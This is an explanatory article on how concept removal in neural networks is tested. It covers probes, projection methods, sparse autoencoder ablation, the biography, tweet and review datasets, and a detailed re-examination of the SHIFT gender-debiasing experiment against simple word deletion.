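# Test beds for evaluating feature ablation and concept removal in neural networks

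## What it means to remove a concept, and what a test of removal needs

Concept removal, also known as concept erasure, means changing a neural network so that a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, disappears from the network's internal activations or stops influencing its output. One motive is fairness, since a program that sorts job applications should not use the applicant's sex. Another is research. If removing a piece of information makes a network's performance on a task collapse, the network was probably relying on that information. Researchers now claim that many methods can remove concepts, and they check these claims with test beds, each of which combines data, a model, measurements and baselines.

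Removal is hard to test because a concept is easy to confuse with the words that usually express it. A method that makes a network insensitive to "she" and "he" will score well on texts where those two words indicate gender, even if the network still responds to every other sign of gender.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The embedding does not yet depend on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

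The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list of numbers at each token's position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Part of the update, called attention, brings in information from other tokens. The rest transforms what is already at that position. The list at a given position and layer is called an activation. A few layers up, the activation at "bank" reflects the whole sentence up to that word.

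Each layer adds to the running list rather than replacing it, so what the embedding of "she" contributed before the first layer can still be present many layers later. The layers have to supply any information that no single token carries, such as the sex of someone the text describes only indirectly.

### Probes

To find out whether an activation carries some piece of information, researchers train a probe on it. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the activation x. Probes are usually linear, which means they base the prediction on a score, w·x + b. Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in x, and b is a learned constant. To compute w·x, we multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the results.

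Suppose activations had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands), and training the probe on biographies gave w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, with a positive score meaning "woman". A biography with the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.6, so the probe classifies it as "woman". Another, with the activation (1, −0.5), scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.8, so the probe classifies it as "man".

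If the probe does well on biographies outside its training data, the activations contain something that predicts gender. As Barez and colleagues warn, it may be only a correlate of the label. For example, if every woman's biography in the data says "she", a probe trained to detect gender is the same as one trained to detect the pronoun. The later layers may also never use what the probe detects.

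### Two ways to take a concept out

The older family of methods removes a direction. Take a vector v of length 1 that points the way the concept varies, and compute

x' = x − (x·v)v.

The product x·v measures how far x extends along v, and the subtraction removes exactly that much. The probe's weights above have length 1, so they can serve as v. For the first biography, x·v is 2.6 and x' is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). For the second, x·v is 0.2 and x' is (0.88, −0.66). The old probe now gives both a score of −1 and classifies every biography as a man's. On data with equal numbers of women and men, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

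But the two activations still differ. If women's biographies tend to be near 1.44 on the first number and men's near 0.88, a new probe with a cut at 1.16 can separate them again. Information that a new probe can recover this way is called leakage. One remedy, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that does this in one step, with a proof that covers only linear classifiers.

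The newer family works with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + error.

Each entry i in the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction v_i and an activation f_i that depends on the input. The vector b is constant, and the error is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large or numerous nonzero f_i, so most activations are zero on any given token. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so people afterwards read the texts on which a latent is active to identify what it seems to respond to.

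To remove a concept, a researcher picks the latents that seem to represent it, changes their values f_i and puts the altered sum back into the model. Zero ablation sets f_i to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. If a latent has the value 2.5 on "she" and averages 0.4 over all the biographies, zero ablation subtracts 2.5 v_i at that token and mean ablation subtracts 2.1 v_i. At tokens where the latent is already zero, zero ablation changes nothing and mean ablation adds 0.4 v_i.

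The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation does to the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zeroing a component can push a model far outside its usual range, while averaging deletes only what varies across the reference data and keeps whatever is constant. For example, if the mean for a gender latent comes only from women's biographies, mean ablation writes "woman" into every activation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors using the value from another real input, since the network at least produces such values on its own. Zero is a less arbitrary choice for an SAE latent than for most components, because the latent is usually zero.

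*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives a further reason for zeroing latents. Pushing two or three latents far from their normal values can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over fifty. Zeroing is a stricter test because it eliminates the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the latents that represent it.

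Neither kind of ablation changes the error term. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, although the dictionary had 64 times as many latents as an activation has dimensions. Any information about gender in the error term remains no matter which latents one removes.

### Gone, unused, or behaving differently

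"We removed gender from the model" can mean that the information is gone, that the model no longer uses it, or that the model's behaviour has changed. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

To show that the information is gone, researchers train new probes on the edited activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines a complete removal as one after which the new probe's predictions are spread evenly over the possible values of the concept. This result applies only to the kind of probe tested, since a more flexible classifier may still find some of the information.

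A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this in BERT, a language model that predicts words, by using INLP to remove one grammatical property at a time from its final activations. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) were about as easy to probe, at 92%, but removing them cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Both properties were present, but BERT used only parts of speech at that point in the network. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed word prediction.

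A drop in performance needs its own control, since any large edit may break something. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed equal numbers of random directions. For parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy was 89.7% after random removal and 61.9% after INLP, so most of the drop came from the targeted directions. For dependency labels, which record each word's grammatical relation to another, INLP removed 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have happened whatever the directions encoded. A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that random removal did more harm than INLP in two cases out of three, and that this did not happen with two more precise methods. INLP alone is therefore weak evidence about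 whether a model uses a concept.

Unchanged performance is weak evidence too. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold redundant copies of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

If the information is gone from the activations that feed the rest of the network, the later layers cannot use it. But information can also be present without the later layers using it, as the phrase boundaries show. Changed behaviour alone establishes very little, because the edit may have damaged the model in general or only suppressed an answer that it can still produce. According to *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), further training can recover knowledge that existing methods erase from language models.

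### Words and concepts

A concept, in the definition that Barez and colleagues use, is a unit of information that one can identify as the same across different contexts. That is a demanding standard for removal. Consider two short biographies of a nurse:

> She graduated with honours in 1998 and has years of experience in patient education.

> A nurse since 1998, back on the ward a year after giving birth to twins, with years of experience in patient education.

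In the first biography, the only evidence that the nurse is a woman is the token "She". On texts of this kind, an edit that cancels the contribution of that token's embedding will look exactly like an edit that removes gender. The second biography has no pronoun or gendered noun, but every reader can still tell the subject's gender.

Surface-level removal works only for the words or forms in which the concept appeared in the test data, so it would fail on the second biography. Concept-level removal works however a text expresses or implies the concept. A method that scores well by handling a few telltale words relies on a token-level shortcut.

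Real biographies contain a good deal of the second kind of evidence. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from a large collection of online biographies, then trained classifiers to predict the subject's gender from the remaining text. The paper balanced the data so that each occupation had as many women as men, which made occupation useless for predicting gender. A classifier that used only which words were present reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%, where chance is 50%. The most predictive words included "husband" and "mother".

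The line between removing surface words and removing a concept depends partly on how long the list of deleted words is, since the list could also include "husband" and "mother". But De-Arteaga and colleagues found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. In practice, a test of concept-level removal has to include expressions of the concept that were not used to fit the method. The same problem occurs in image generators. *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods and found that "erased" concepts often came back when a prompt described them without naming them.

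### The parts of a test bed

Every test bed has six parts, though papers do not always state them explicitly. One example is the experiment by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that distinguishes nurses from professors. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the latents the classifier uses and ablates those irrelevant to its task.

| Part | What it settles | In the experiment of Marks and colleagues |
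|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Which texts carry the concept, and in what form | Biographies with labels for profession and gender |
| Model and layer | Where the activations come from | A linear classifier on activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model |
| Selection rule | Which directions or latents to remove | Latents with a large effect on the classifier that a person judges irrelevant to profession |
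| Intervention | What happens to them | Zero ablation |
| Readout | What counts as success | Accuracy on profession and on gender, and accuracy in the worst group |
| Baselines | What the score would be without the method | Among others, ablating neurons and a classifier trained on balanced data |

In the ambiguous training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can reach a perfect score by learning only gender. The classifier is then tested on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever of these four groups it classifies least accurately. This score is low if the classifier still labels male nurses as professors, even when its average accuracy is fairly high.

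The rule for selecting latents deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A rule that picks latents using gender labels from balanced data uses information that a person reading latents does not have, so a fair comparison between the two must account for that.

A readout also needs to include something that the removal should leave unchanged. Concepts in real data overlap, so removing one risks damaging others that correlate with it. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) identifies this as the central difficulty of erasure. For example, if most nurses in the data are women, an edit that targets gender can easily remove some of the information about being a nurse. A removal's specificity is the extent to which it spares other concepts and abilities.

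Scores need baselines to be interpretable. The unedited classifier is the lower reference point. An oracle, meaning a classifier trained on balanced data, shows roughly what score is attainable when gender is no help in training. Removing random directions or latents, as many as the method removes, shows how much effect any edit of that size would have. The simplest baseline is to delete the gendered words from the text and retrain the classifier. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that methods built on SAEs should have to beat simple alternatives like this one, and that the nurse and professor biographies are too easy a test to show whether they can. If word deletion scores as well as the method, the test provides no evidence that the method removed more than words.

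## The datasets in common use and how each one expresses the concept

The usual tests use three collections: biographies labeled for profession and gender, tweets labeled for sentiment and race, and Amazon reviews labeled for product category and sentiment. Whether deleting words can work as well as a removal method depends on the texts and on where their labels come from. The gender labels come entirely from words in the biographies, and the race labels come partly from words in the tweets, so token-level shortcuts are hard to rule out.

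### Bias in Bios: profession and gender

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". This gave them 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens long. The first sentence states the occupation, so a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography.

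Copies of the data differ slightly in size. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, used 393,423 biographies because others had disappeared from the web. In the Hugging Face copy, about 30% of the subjects are professors, 5% are nurses and 54% are men.

The gender labels come from pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues reasoned that people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person, so the pronoun probably matches the gender they identify with. The notes Microsoft published with the data describe the label as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that a binary label leaves out people who fit neither category.

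In the raw text, a few tokens determine the label, so a rule that counts "she" and "her" against "he" and "his" should reproduce it almost perfectly. A probe trained on these labels may therefore detect only pronouns, and an edit fitted to them may target only pronouns.

The rule also cannot label a biography that has no gendered pronoun. In the earlier example, the biography of the nurse who gave birth to twins could not have been given a gender label. Bias in Bios therefore lacks texts that show gender only indirectly, which would best separate surface-level from concept-level removal.

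### What remained after scrubbing

In the deletion experiment mentioned earlier, which they call "scrubbing", De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the subject's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They then trained three kinds of occupation classifier with and without the deleted words. One was a "bag of words" classifier, which used only which words were present, one averaged the words' embeddings, and one was a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order.

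The measure of bias is the gender gap in true positive rates, which for a given occupation is the share of women in it whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men. With all words present, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains.

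The gaps correlated with each occupation's sex ratio. Scrubbing, which removed pronouns, narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women remained high after scrubbing, falling from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag of words, from 0.86 to 0.71 for averaged embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the recurrent network.

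In a separate check, the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gender words for their opposites. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network.

The accuracies reported earlier for predicting gender from scrubbed text, 65.5% and 68.2%, are a useful baseline for removal methods. A method that lowers a gender probe's accuracy from nearly 100% to 66% on similar data does only about as well as deleting first names and eleven words. Newer language models can probably extract more from scrubbed text than the classifiers of 2019, so each test needs its own baseline, computed with the model being tested.

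When trained on scrubbed biographies, the recurrent network also compensated for the missing words by giving "women" more weight in its occupation predictions than the version trained on full text did. When the researchers ran it on unscrubbed biographies, it gave a good deal of weight to "she", although that word never appeared in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the network's pretrained word embeddings, which already related "she" to words in the scrubbed text. Deleting words from the training text therefore doesn't make a classifier insensitive to them, so a fair word-deletion baseline has to delete them from the test text as well.

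The original release contains both raw and scrubbed versions of every biography. The Hugging Face copy keeps the pronouns, so using it unmodified means testing removal on text where the label is explicit. For example, when Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a bag-of-words classifier, the four words whose weights changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her".

### DIAL: sentiment or mention, and race

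DIAL ("dialectal tweets") gets its race labels from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They wanted a large sample of the African-American English dialect. They selected 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users from those sent in the United States in 2013 with a known location. Because Twitter does not record race, they looked up the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of those areas over each user's tweets.

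Location is only half of the label. The researchers fitted a statistical model with four "topics", one each for the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. Each topic is a list of word probabilities. The model works out which words go with which neighbourhoods, and at the same time estimates the mix of topics in every tweet. Roughly, its rule for the weight of a topic in a tweet is

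(n + 10p) / (N + 10).

Here N is the number of words in the tweet, n is the number currently assigned to the topic, and p is that group's share of the population where the author tweets. The neighbourhood's demographics therefore have the same weight as ten words of the tweet.

Suppose an author writes two ten-word tweets from places where 70% of residents are Black. If the model assigns every word of one tweet to the African-American topic, its weight is (10 + 7)/20 = 0.85. If it assigns none of the other tweet's words to that topic, that tweet's weight is (0 + 7)/20 = 0.35. Both tweets have the same author and neighbourhood demographics, so the difference comes only from their words.

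Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned these tweets into a removal test. They kept only tweets whose race label had a probability above 80%. The first tweet in the example qualifies as African-American English but the second does not, so the filter favours tweets with telltale words. They describe the data as an extreme case, in which the language is very predictive of the attribute.

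The target labels also come from the tweets. For DIAL-Sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg sorted tweets into positive and negative by their emojis and then removed the emojis. Without the emojis, some labels are close to arbitrary, as with "I can't take Amanda seriously". For DIAL-Mention, the task is to tell whether a tweet addresses another user with an @ sign, which they also removed. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. Classifiers trained for each label reached 67.4% on sentiment, 81.2% on mentions and 83.9% on race, so race was easier to detect than sentiment.

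Many of the words that indicate race in these tweets are unusual spellings. Blodgett and colleagues list "sholl" ("sure"), which is about 1,800 times as likely under the African-American topic as under the others. The ratio is about 930 for "iont" ("I don't") and 810 for "talmbout" ("talking about"). Deleting a list of eleven words could not remove the information about race from these tweets. Of the words most strongly tied to the African-American topic, 79% are missing from a dictionary of 627,685 words, compared with 58% for the white topic.

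The label reflects differences in grammar as well as spelling. Constructions such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, are about twelve times as common in text from users whom the model associates with African-American English as in text from users it associates with white English. The model uses only single words, with no information about grammar, so this difference is good evidence that it found a real dialect.

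The race labels also reflect things other than dialect. Elazar and Goldberg list tweets whose race label new classifiers could still recover after an attempt to remove it. The tweets labelled African-American include "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house", and those labelled white include "I want to be tan again" and several complaints about homework. Tanning relates to skin colour and homework to age, rather than to dialect.

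A method that "removes race" from DIAL therefore removes a mixture of spelling, grammar and subject matter. *Shielded Representations* (2023), which tested an erasure method on both DIAL and Bias in Bios, calls the dialect label a proxy for the author's racial identity. But Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and that not all its speakers are African-American. Results on DIAL provide very little evidence of whether a method would hide the race of a Black author who writes about her own life in standard English.

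### Amazon reviews: product category and sentiment

The third collection, Amazon Reviews 2023, is far larger. It covers 1996 to 2023 and contains 571.5 million reviews of 48.2 million products by 54.5 million users, according to *Sentiment-Aware Recommendation Systems in E-Commerce* (2025). *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (2024) built the collection by sampling users from public Amazon pages and gathering every review each one had written. Each user's history is therefore complete, but some reviews of a given product may be missing. These gaps matter little for removal tests, which use only a few thousand reviews.

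The product category comes from the shop's listing and the sentiment label from the reviewer's star rating, so neither label depends on the review's wording. Reviewers often use obvious words such as "love" or "waste", but a complaint like "lasted two days" contains no negative word and still comes with one star. Reviews like this stay in the data with their labels, so someone removing sentiment from the dataset would have no short list of words to start from.

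That makes the reviews a better test in principle, but they may not be harder in practice, since a probe may still do well using only a few dozen common words. Only a scrubbing experiment like the one on the biographies could show whether they are harder.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the reviews to SAE testing in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They paired categories, such as books with CDs and vinyl, software with electronics, or pet supplies with office products. They did not use the reviews with Pythia-70M because probes on that small model identified the category poorly.

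### Ambiguous and balanced sets

To turn any of these collections into a test, researchers choose two values of each attribute and sort the texts into four cells. Karvonen and colleagues do this in *SAEBench* for both the biographies and the reviews. With professors and nurses, the cells look like this:

| Cell | Share of the ambiguous set | Share of the balanced set | Output of a classifier that uses only gender |
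|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 50% | 25% | "Professor" (correct) |
| Female professors | 0% | 25% | "Nurse" (wrong) |
| Male nurses | 0% | 25% | "Professor" (wrong) |
| Female nurses | 50% | 25% | "Nurse" (correct) |

The ambiguous set contains no female professors or male nurses, the only examples that show whether a classifier has learned profession or gender. A balanced set can be at most four times as large as the smallest group defined by profession and gender, so the small number of male nurses limits how much balanced data is available.

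The tests on DIAL use a milder skew. Elazar and Goldberg made one race account for 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets overall. They trained a network on sentiment alone, then trained a new probe to predict race from its activations. The probe was 64.5% accurate when the network had been trained on balanced tweets and 73.5% accurate when it had been trained on skewed ones, so the skew made the network encode more about race.

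Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe itself on balanced tweets in both cases, because on skewed tweets a probe could do well by detecting sentiment and guessing the race that usually goes with it. Any measurement of leakage needs balanced probe data for the same reason.

### Averages and worst groups

Suppose a classifier labels three of the four cells perfectly but gets only 20% of male nurses right. Its average accuracy on the balanced set is still 80%, so the failure is visible only in the worst-group accuracy of 20%.

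On skewed data, average accuracy can improve as the bias grows. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the racial skew in DIAL-Sentiment from none to 80/20. Without any concept removal, their classifier's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, while the difference in true positive rates between the two racial groups rose from 19 to 45 percentage points. Choosing a classifier by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the most biased one. Relying on race can raise accuracy only when the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets, as they presumably did here.

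Balancing the test set removes that illusion, but average accuracy can still hide poor performance on the worst group. Marks and colleagues compared ablating latents selected by a person with ablating latents selected using gender labels. Both gave an average profession accuracy of 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with the person's selection and 62.9% with the label-based selection.

Researchers also commonly score one classifier on both attributes, counting "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman". Karvonen and colleagues (2024) note that a probe trained on an ambiguous set and scored this way can average at most 75% over the two labels. This limit follows from arithmetic and applies to every classifier, though they explain it as a trade-off between two signals.

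Call a biography "matching" if it belongs to a male professor or a female nurse, and "conflicting" otherwise. Half of the balanced set is of each type. Let a be the share of matching biographies for which the classifier gives the right profession, and c the same share for conflicting ones. On a matching biography, the output is right about both attributes or wrong about both. On a conflicting one, it is always right about exactly one. So

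profession accuracy = (a + c)/2,

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c)/2.

The average of the two is (2a + 1)/4, which does not depend on c and cannot exceed 3/4 because a is at most 1. A perfect profession classifier scores 100% and 50%, a pure gender classifier scores 50% and 100%, and a mixture falls in between.

The measured values are very close to this limit. For professors and nurses, the probe that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M scored 77% on gender and 72% on profession, so it relied more on gender. Their probe on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, relied more on profession, scoring 64% on gender and 86% on profession.

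With Gemma-2-2B, the researchers therefore often reversed the test, removing profession and checking whether gender accuracy improved. A score on Bias in Bios may reflect the removal of profession, which no pronoun expresses, so readers need to check which attribute the researchers removed.

The equations can also be used to estimate group accuracies from published averages. Before any removal, the classifier of Marks and colleagues had a profession accuracy of 61.9% and a gender accuracy of 87.4%. Solving for a and c gives about 99% and 24.5%, so the classifier labelled nearly every male professor and female nurse correctly, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses. The second figure is consistent with the reported worst-group accuracy of 24.4%.

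The two accuracies are not independent evidence. Their sum cannot exceed 150%, so if an edit raises profession accuracy to 90%, gender accuracy can be at most 60%. A paper that reports both the rise in profession accuracy and the fall in gender accuracy mostly reports the same fact twice. The fall shows that the classifier's output no longer follows gender, but the activations may still encode it.

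Worst-group accuracy is a limited measure on the biographies because pronouns define the groups, such as male nurses. An edit that only cancels pronouns can therefore raise the score substantially.

### Why researchers still use these sets

Papers from 2026 still use this data. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, demonstrate their method by removing gender from Bias in Bios. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use the same task for their main result. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) scores SAEs with the spurious-correlation test from *SAEBench* and explains the test using the example of male professors and female nurses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits such tests and describes the same score, which still uses two datasets.

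One reason to keep using these datasets is that they make methods easier to compare. Simai and colleagues can plot their method against Akbari and colleagues' and several older ones because all of them are tested on the same task. With a new dataset, someone would have to rerun the earlier methods before making that comparison.

The other reason is that the biographies are real text. Clues such as "husband" and "women" occur in them naturally, whereas an invented dataset contains only the clues its designers thought of. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the remaining signal may come from differences in how women and men present themselves, or in what they specialise in within an occupation.

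Of the datasets in common use, the raw biographies are the weakest test of concept-level removal. In 2024 experiments on classifying professors and nurses, Karvonen and colleagues raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86% by ablating latents only at the embedding, where each token's activation is still independent of its neighbours. Adding ablations in five layers raised it only to 88%. Since nearly all of the gain could be had from single tokens, a high score on this pair of professions cannot show that a method removes the concept.

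That is a stronger reason to stop relying on the raw biographies alone than to abandon them. The scrubbed versions already exist, so reporting results on both would take little effort and keep the comparison with earlier work. DIAL can't be fixed as easily, because its race labels depend on too many words to delete.

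## A worked case: removing gender from a biography classifier

In the first test of SHIFT, Marks and colleagues reported that ablating 55 latents removed most of a biography classifier's reliance on gender. Tim Hua later got a nearly identical result with a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles from the biographies. The published numbers are detailed enough to compare the two methods closely.

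### Why SHIFT needs a person

SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Marks and colleagues designed it to repair a classifier when no available labels separate the attribute it should use from the one it shouldn't. This can happen when the data for each class comes from a different source, so that the source always predicts the class.

The ambiguous set is designed to create this problem. A probe trained on its gender labels would be identical to one trained on its profession labels, so INLP would project out a direction that mixes both attributes. SHIFT relies on the person who inspects the latents to distinguish gender from profession.

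### Finding the latents the classifier uses

The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. For each biography, Marks and colleagues took the activations after the fifth layer (layer 4, counting from zero) and averaged them over all tokens (mean-pooling). This turns a biography of any length into one list of 512 numbers. They trained only the probe. In preliminary trials, using just the last token's activation worked slightly worse.

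To find what the probe relied on, SHIFT used sixteen SAEs, one at the embedding and three in each of the first five layers. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, so there are more than half a million candidates, too many for anyone to read. SHIFT therefore first ranks them by their effect on the classifier's loss, the number that training reduces. A latent's effect is the change in the loss when we set its activation to zero.

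Half a million ablations would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects. They measured how steeply the loss changes with the latent's activation at ten values between zero and the actual activation, then multiplied the average slope by the change in activation from its actual value to zero. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on "she" and the average slope is −0.3, so raising the activation lowers the loss. Setting the activation to zero changes it by −2, so the loss should rise by about (−2) × (−0.3) = 0.6.

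The procedure sums these effects over the tokens in each biography, then averages the totals across biographies. A cut-off of 0.1 left 67 latents. Marks and colleagues call such a set of latents and the connections between them a circuit. Because the loss depends on the ambiguous labels, the ranking includes any latent that helps predict them, whether it reflects profession or gender.

### Choosing what to ablate

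For each of the 67 latents, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. The texts came from The Pile, a large general collection, so this step needed no additional labelled biographies.

The researchers kept one latent in layer 2 that responded to nursing words such as "RN" and "nurse". They ablated another, in the attention part of layer 3, that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. In all, they judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession and kept 12. They note that many latents in the circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names, an early hint that the method might work mostly on words.

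The last, optional step is to retrain the probe on the same ambiguous biographies after zeroing the 55 latents, using activations from the altered model. Gender still predicts every label in these biographies, so the new probe could learn the bias again if the ablation left gender easy to read from the activations.

### The results

| Classifier | Uses balanced data | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
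|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neuron skyline | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Feature skyline | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ablation raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points, and retraining added 4.6 more. Retraining also raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 89.0%, so the probe did not go back to relying on gender.

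SHIFT matches the oracle's average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 2.9 points lower, so the statement on Marks and colleagues' project page that SHIFT performs as well as training on balanced data is true only of average accuracy. By the equations in the previous section, the retrained probe correctly classifies 95.1% of male professors and female nurses but only 91.1% of female professors and male nurses. The oracle's figures are 92.4% and 93.6%. The probe therefore still depends slightly on gender after SHIFT.

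As a control, the researchers ablated the same number of latents chosen at random. Profession accuracy stayed at 61.8% and worst-group accuracy at 24.4%. The choice of latents therefore matters, but this control can't distinguish latents that represent a concept from latents that respond to a few words.

### Baselines and skylines

Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) is the only competing method in the table that works under the same restriction as SHIFT. Marks and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical images. They chose twenty keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", with ten for each profession. For each keyword, they took the model's activation and subtracted the average over all twenty. They then represented each biography as twenty numbers, one for its similarity to each keyword, and trained a probe on only those numbers.

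None of the keywords refers to gender, so the probe has to rely on concepts related to the two jobs. Some bias remains, possibly because the model's activations for "nurse" resemble those for a text about a woman for reasons unrelated to nursing. Still, twenty hand-picked words raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 67.7% without an SAE.

A "skyline" is a comparison that uses information unavailable to the method being tested, to estimate how well that method could do. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues zeroed the 55 circuit latents that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. This matched SHIFT's average accuracy, which they took as evidence that the person had chosen well.

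The feature skyline's reported worst-group accuracy, 62.9%, conflicts with the other two figures in its row. If the four groups are equally large, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% mean that the classifier was right about 84.2% of female professors and male nurses taken together, and 92.8% of male professors and female nurses. If any one group were at 62.9%, the other group in its pair would need an accuracy above 100%. One of the numbers is probably an error or comes from different test data, so the human selection's 13-point advantage over the skyline is doubtful.

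The neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons, but sets them to their average values instead of zero. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5%. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because people could interpret almost none of them. Raters gave the main latents for this task an interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the main neurons 36.0.

That is a real advantage for latents, but a fairer baseline would have used many more than 55 neurons. In the same paper's grammar experiments, fewer than 100 latents explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The table also omits the most obvious alternative to SHIFT, deleting the gendered words.

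### Ten latents at the embedding

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, Hua re-examined the experiment, starting from an observation by Diego Caples. Of the 55 ablated latents, 10 belong to the SAE at the embedding and 45 to later parts of the network. Hua ablated each group separately.

Ablating only the 10 embedding latents gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The 10 embedding latents therefore account for 93% of SHIFT's worst-group improvement before retraining, although the model has not yet combined any words at the embedding layer.

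Ablating the other 45 latents more than doubles the original worst-group accuracy. But some of them could be detecting "she" or "he" in later layers, so this result doesn't show that SHIFT also works on a broader concept of gender.

### Deleting the words

Hua then dropped the SAEs, deleted pronouns (including possessives) and gendered titles from the biographies, and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. On activations from layer 1, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% in the worst group. SHIFT with retraining had reached 93.1% and 89.0%.

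The two probes use different layers, however. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Hua gives no worst-group accuracy for that layer.

| Method | Layer of the probe | New probe trained after the edit | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating 45 later latents | 4 | No | 84% | 58.5% |
| Ablating 10 embedding latents | 4 | No | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating all 55 (SHIFT) | 4 | No | 88.5% | 76.0% |
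| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | Yes | 93.1% | 89.0% |
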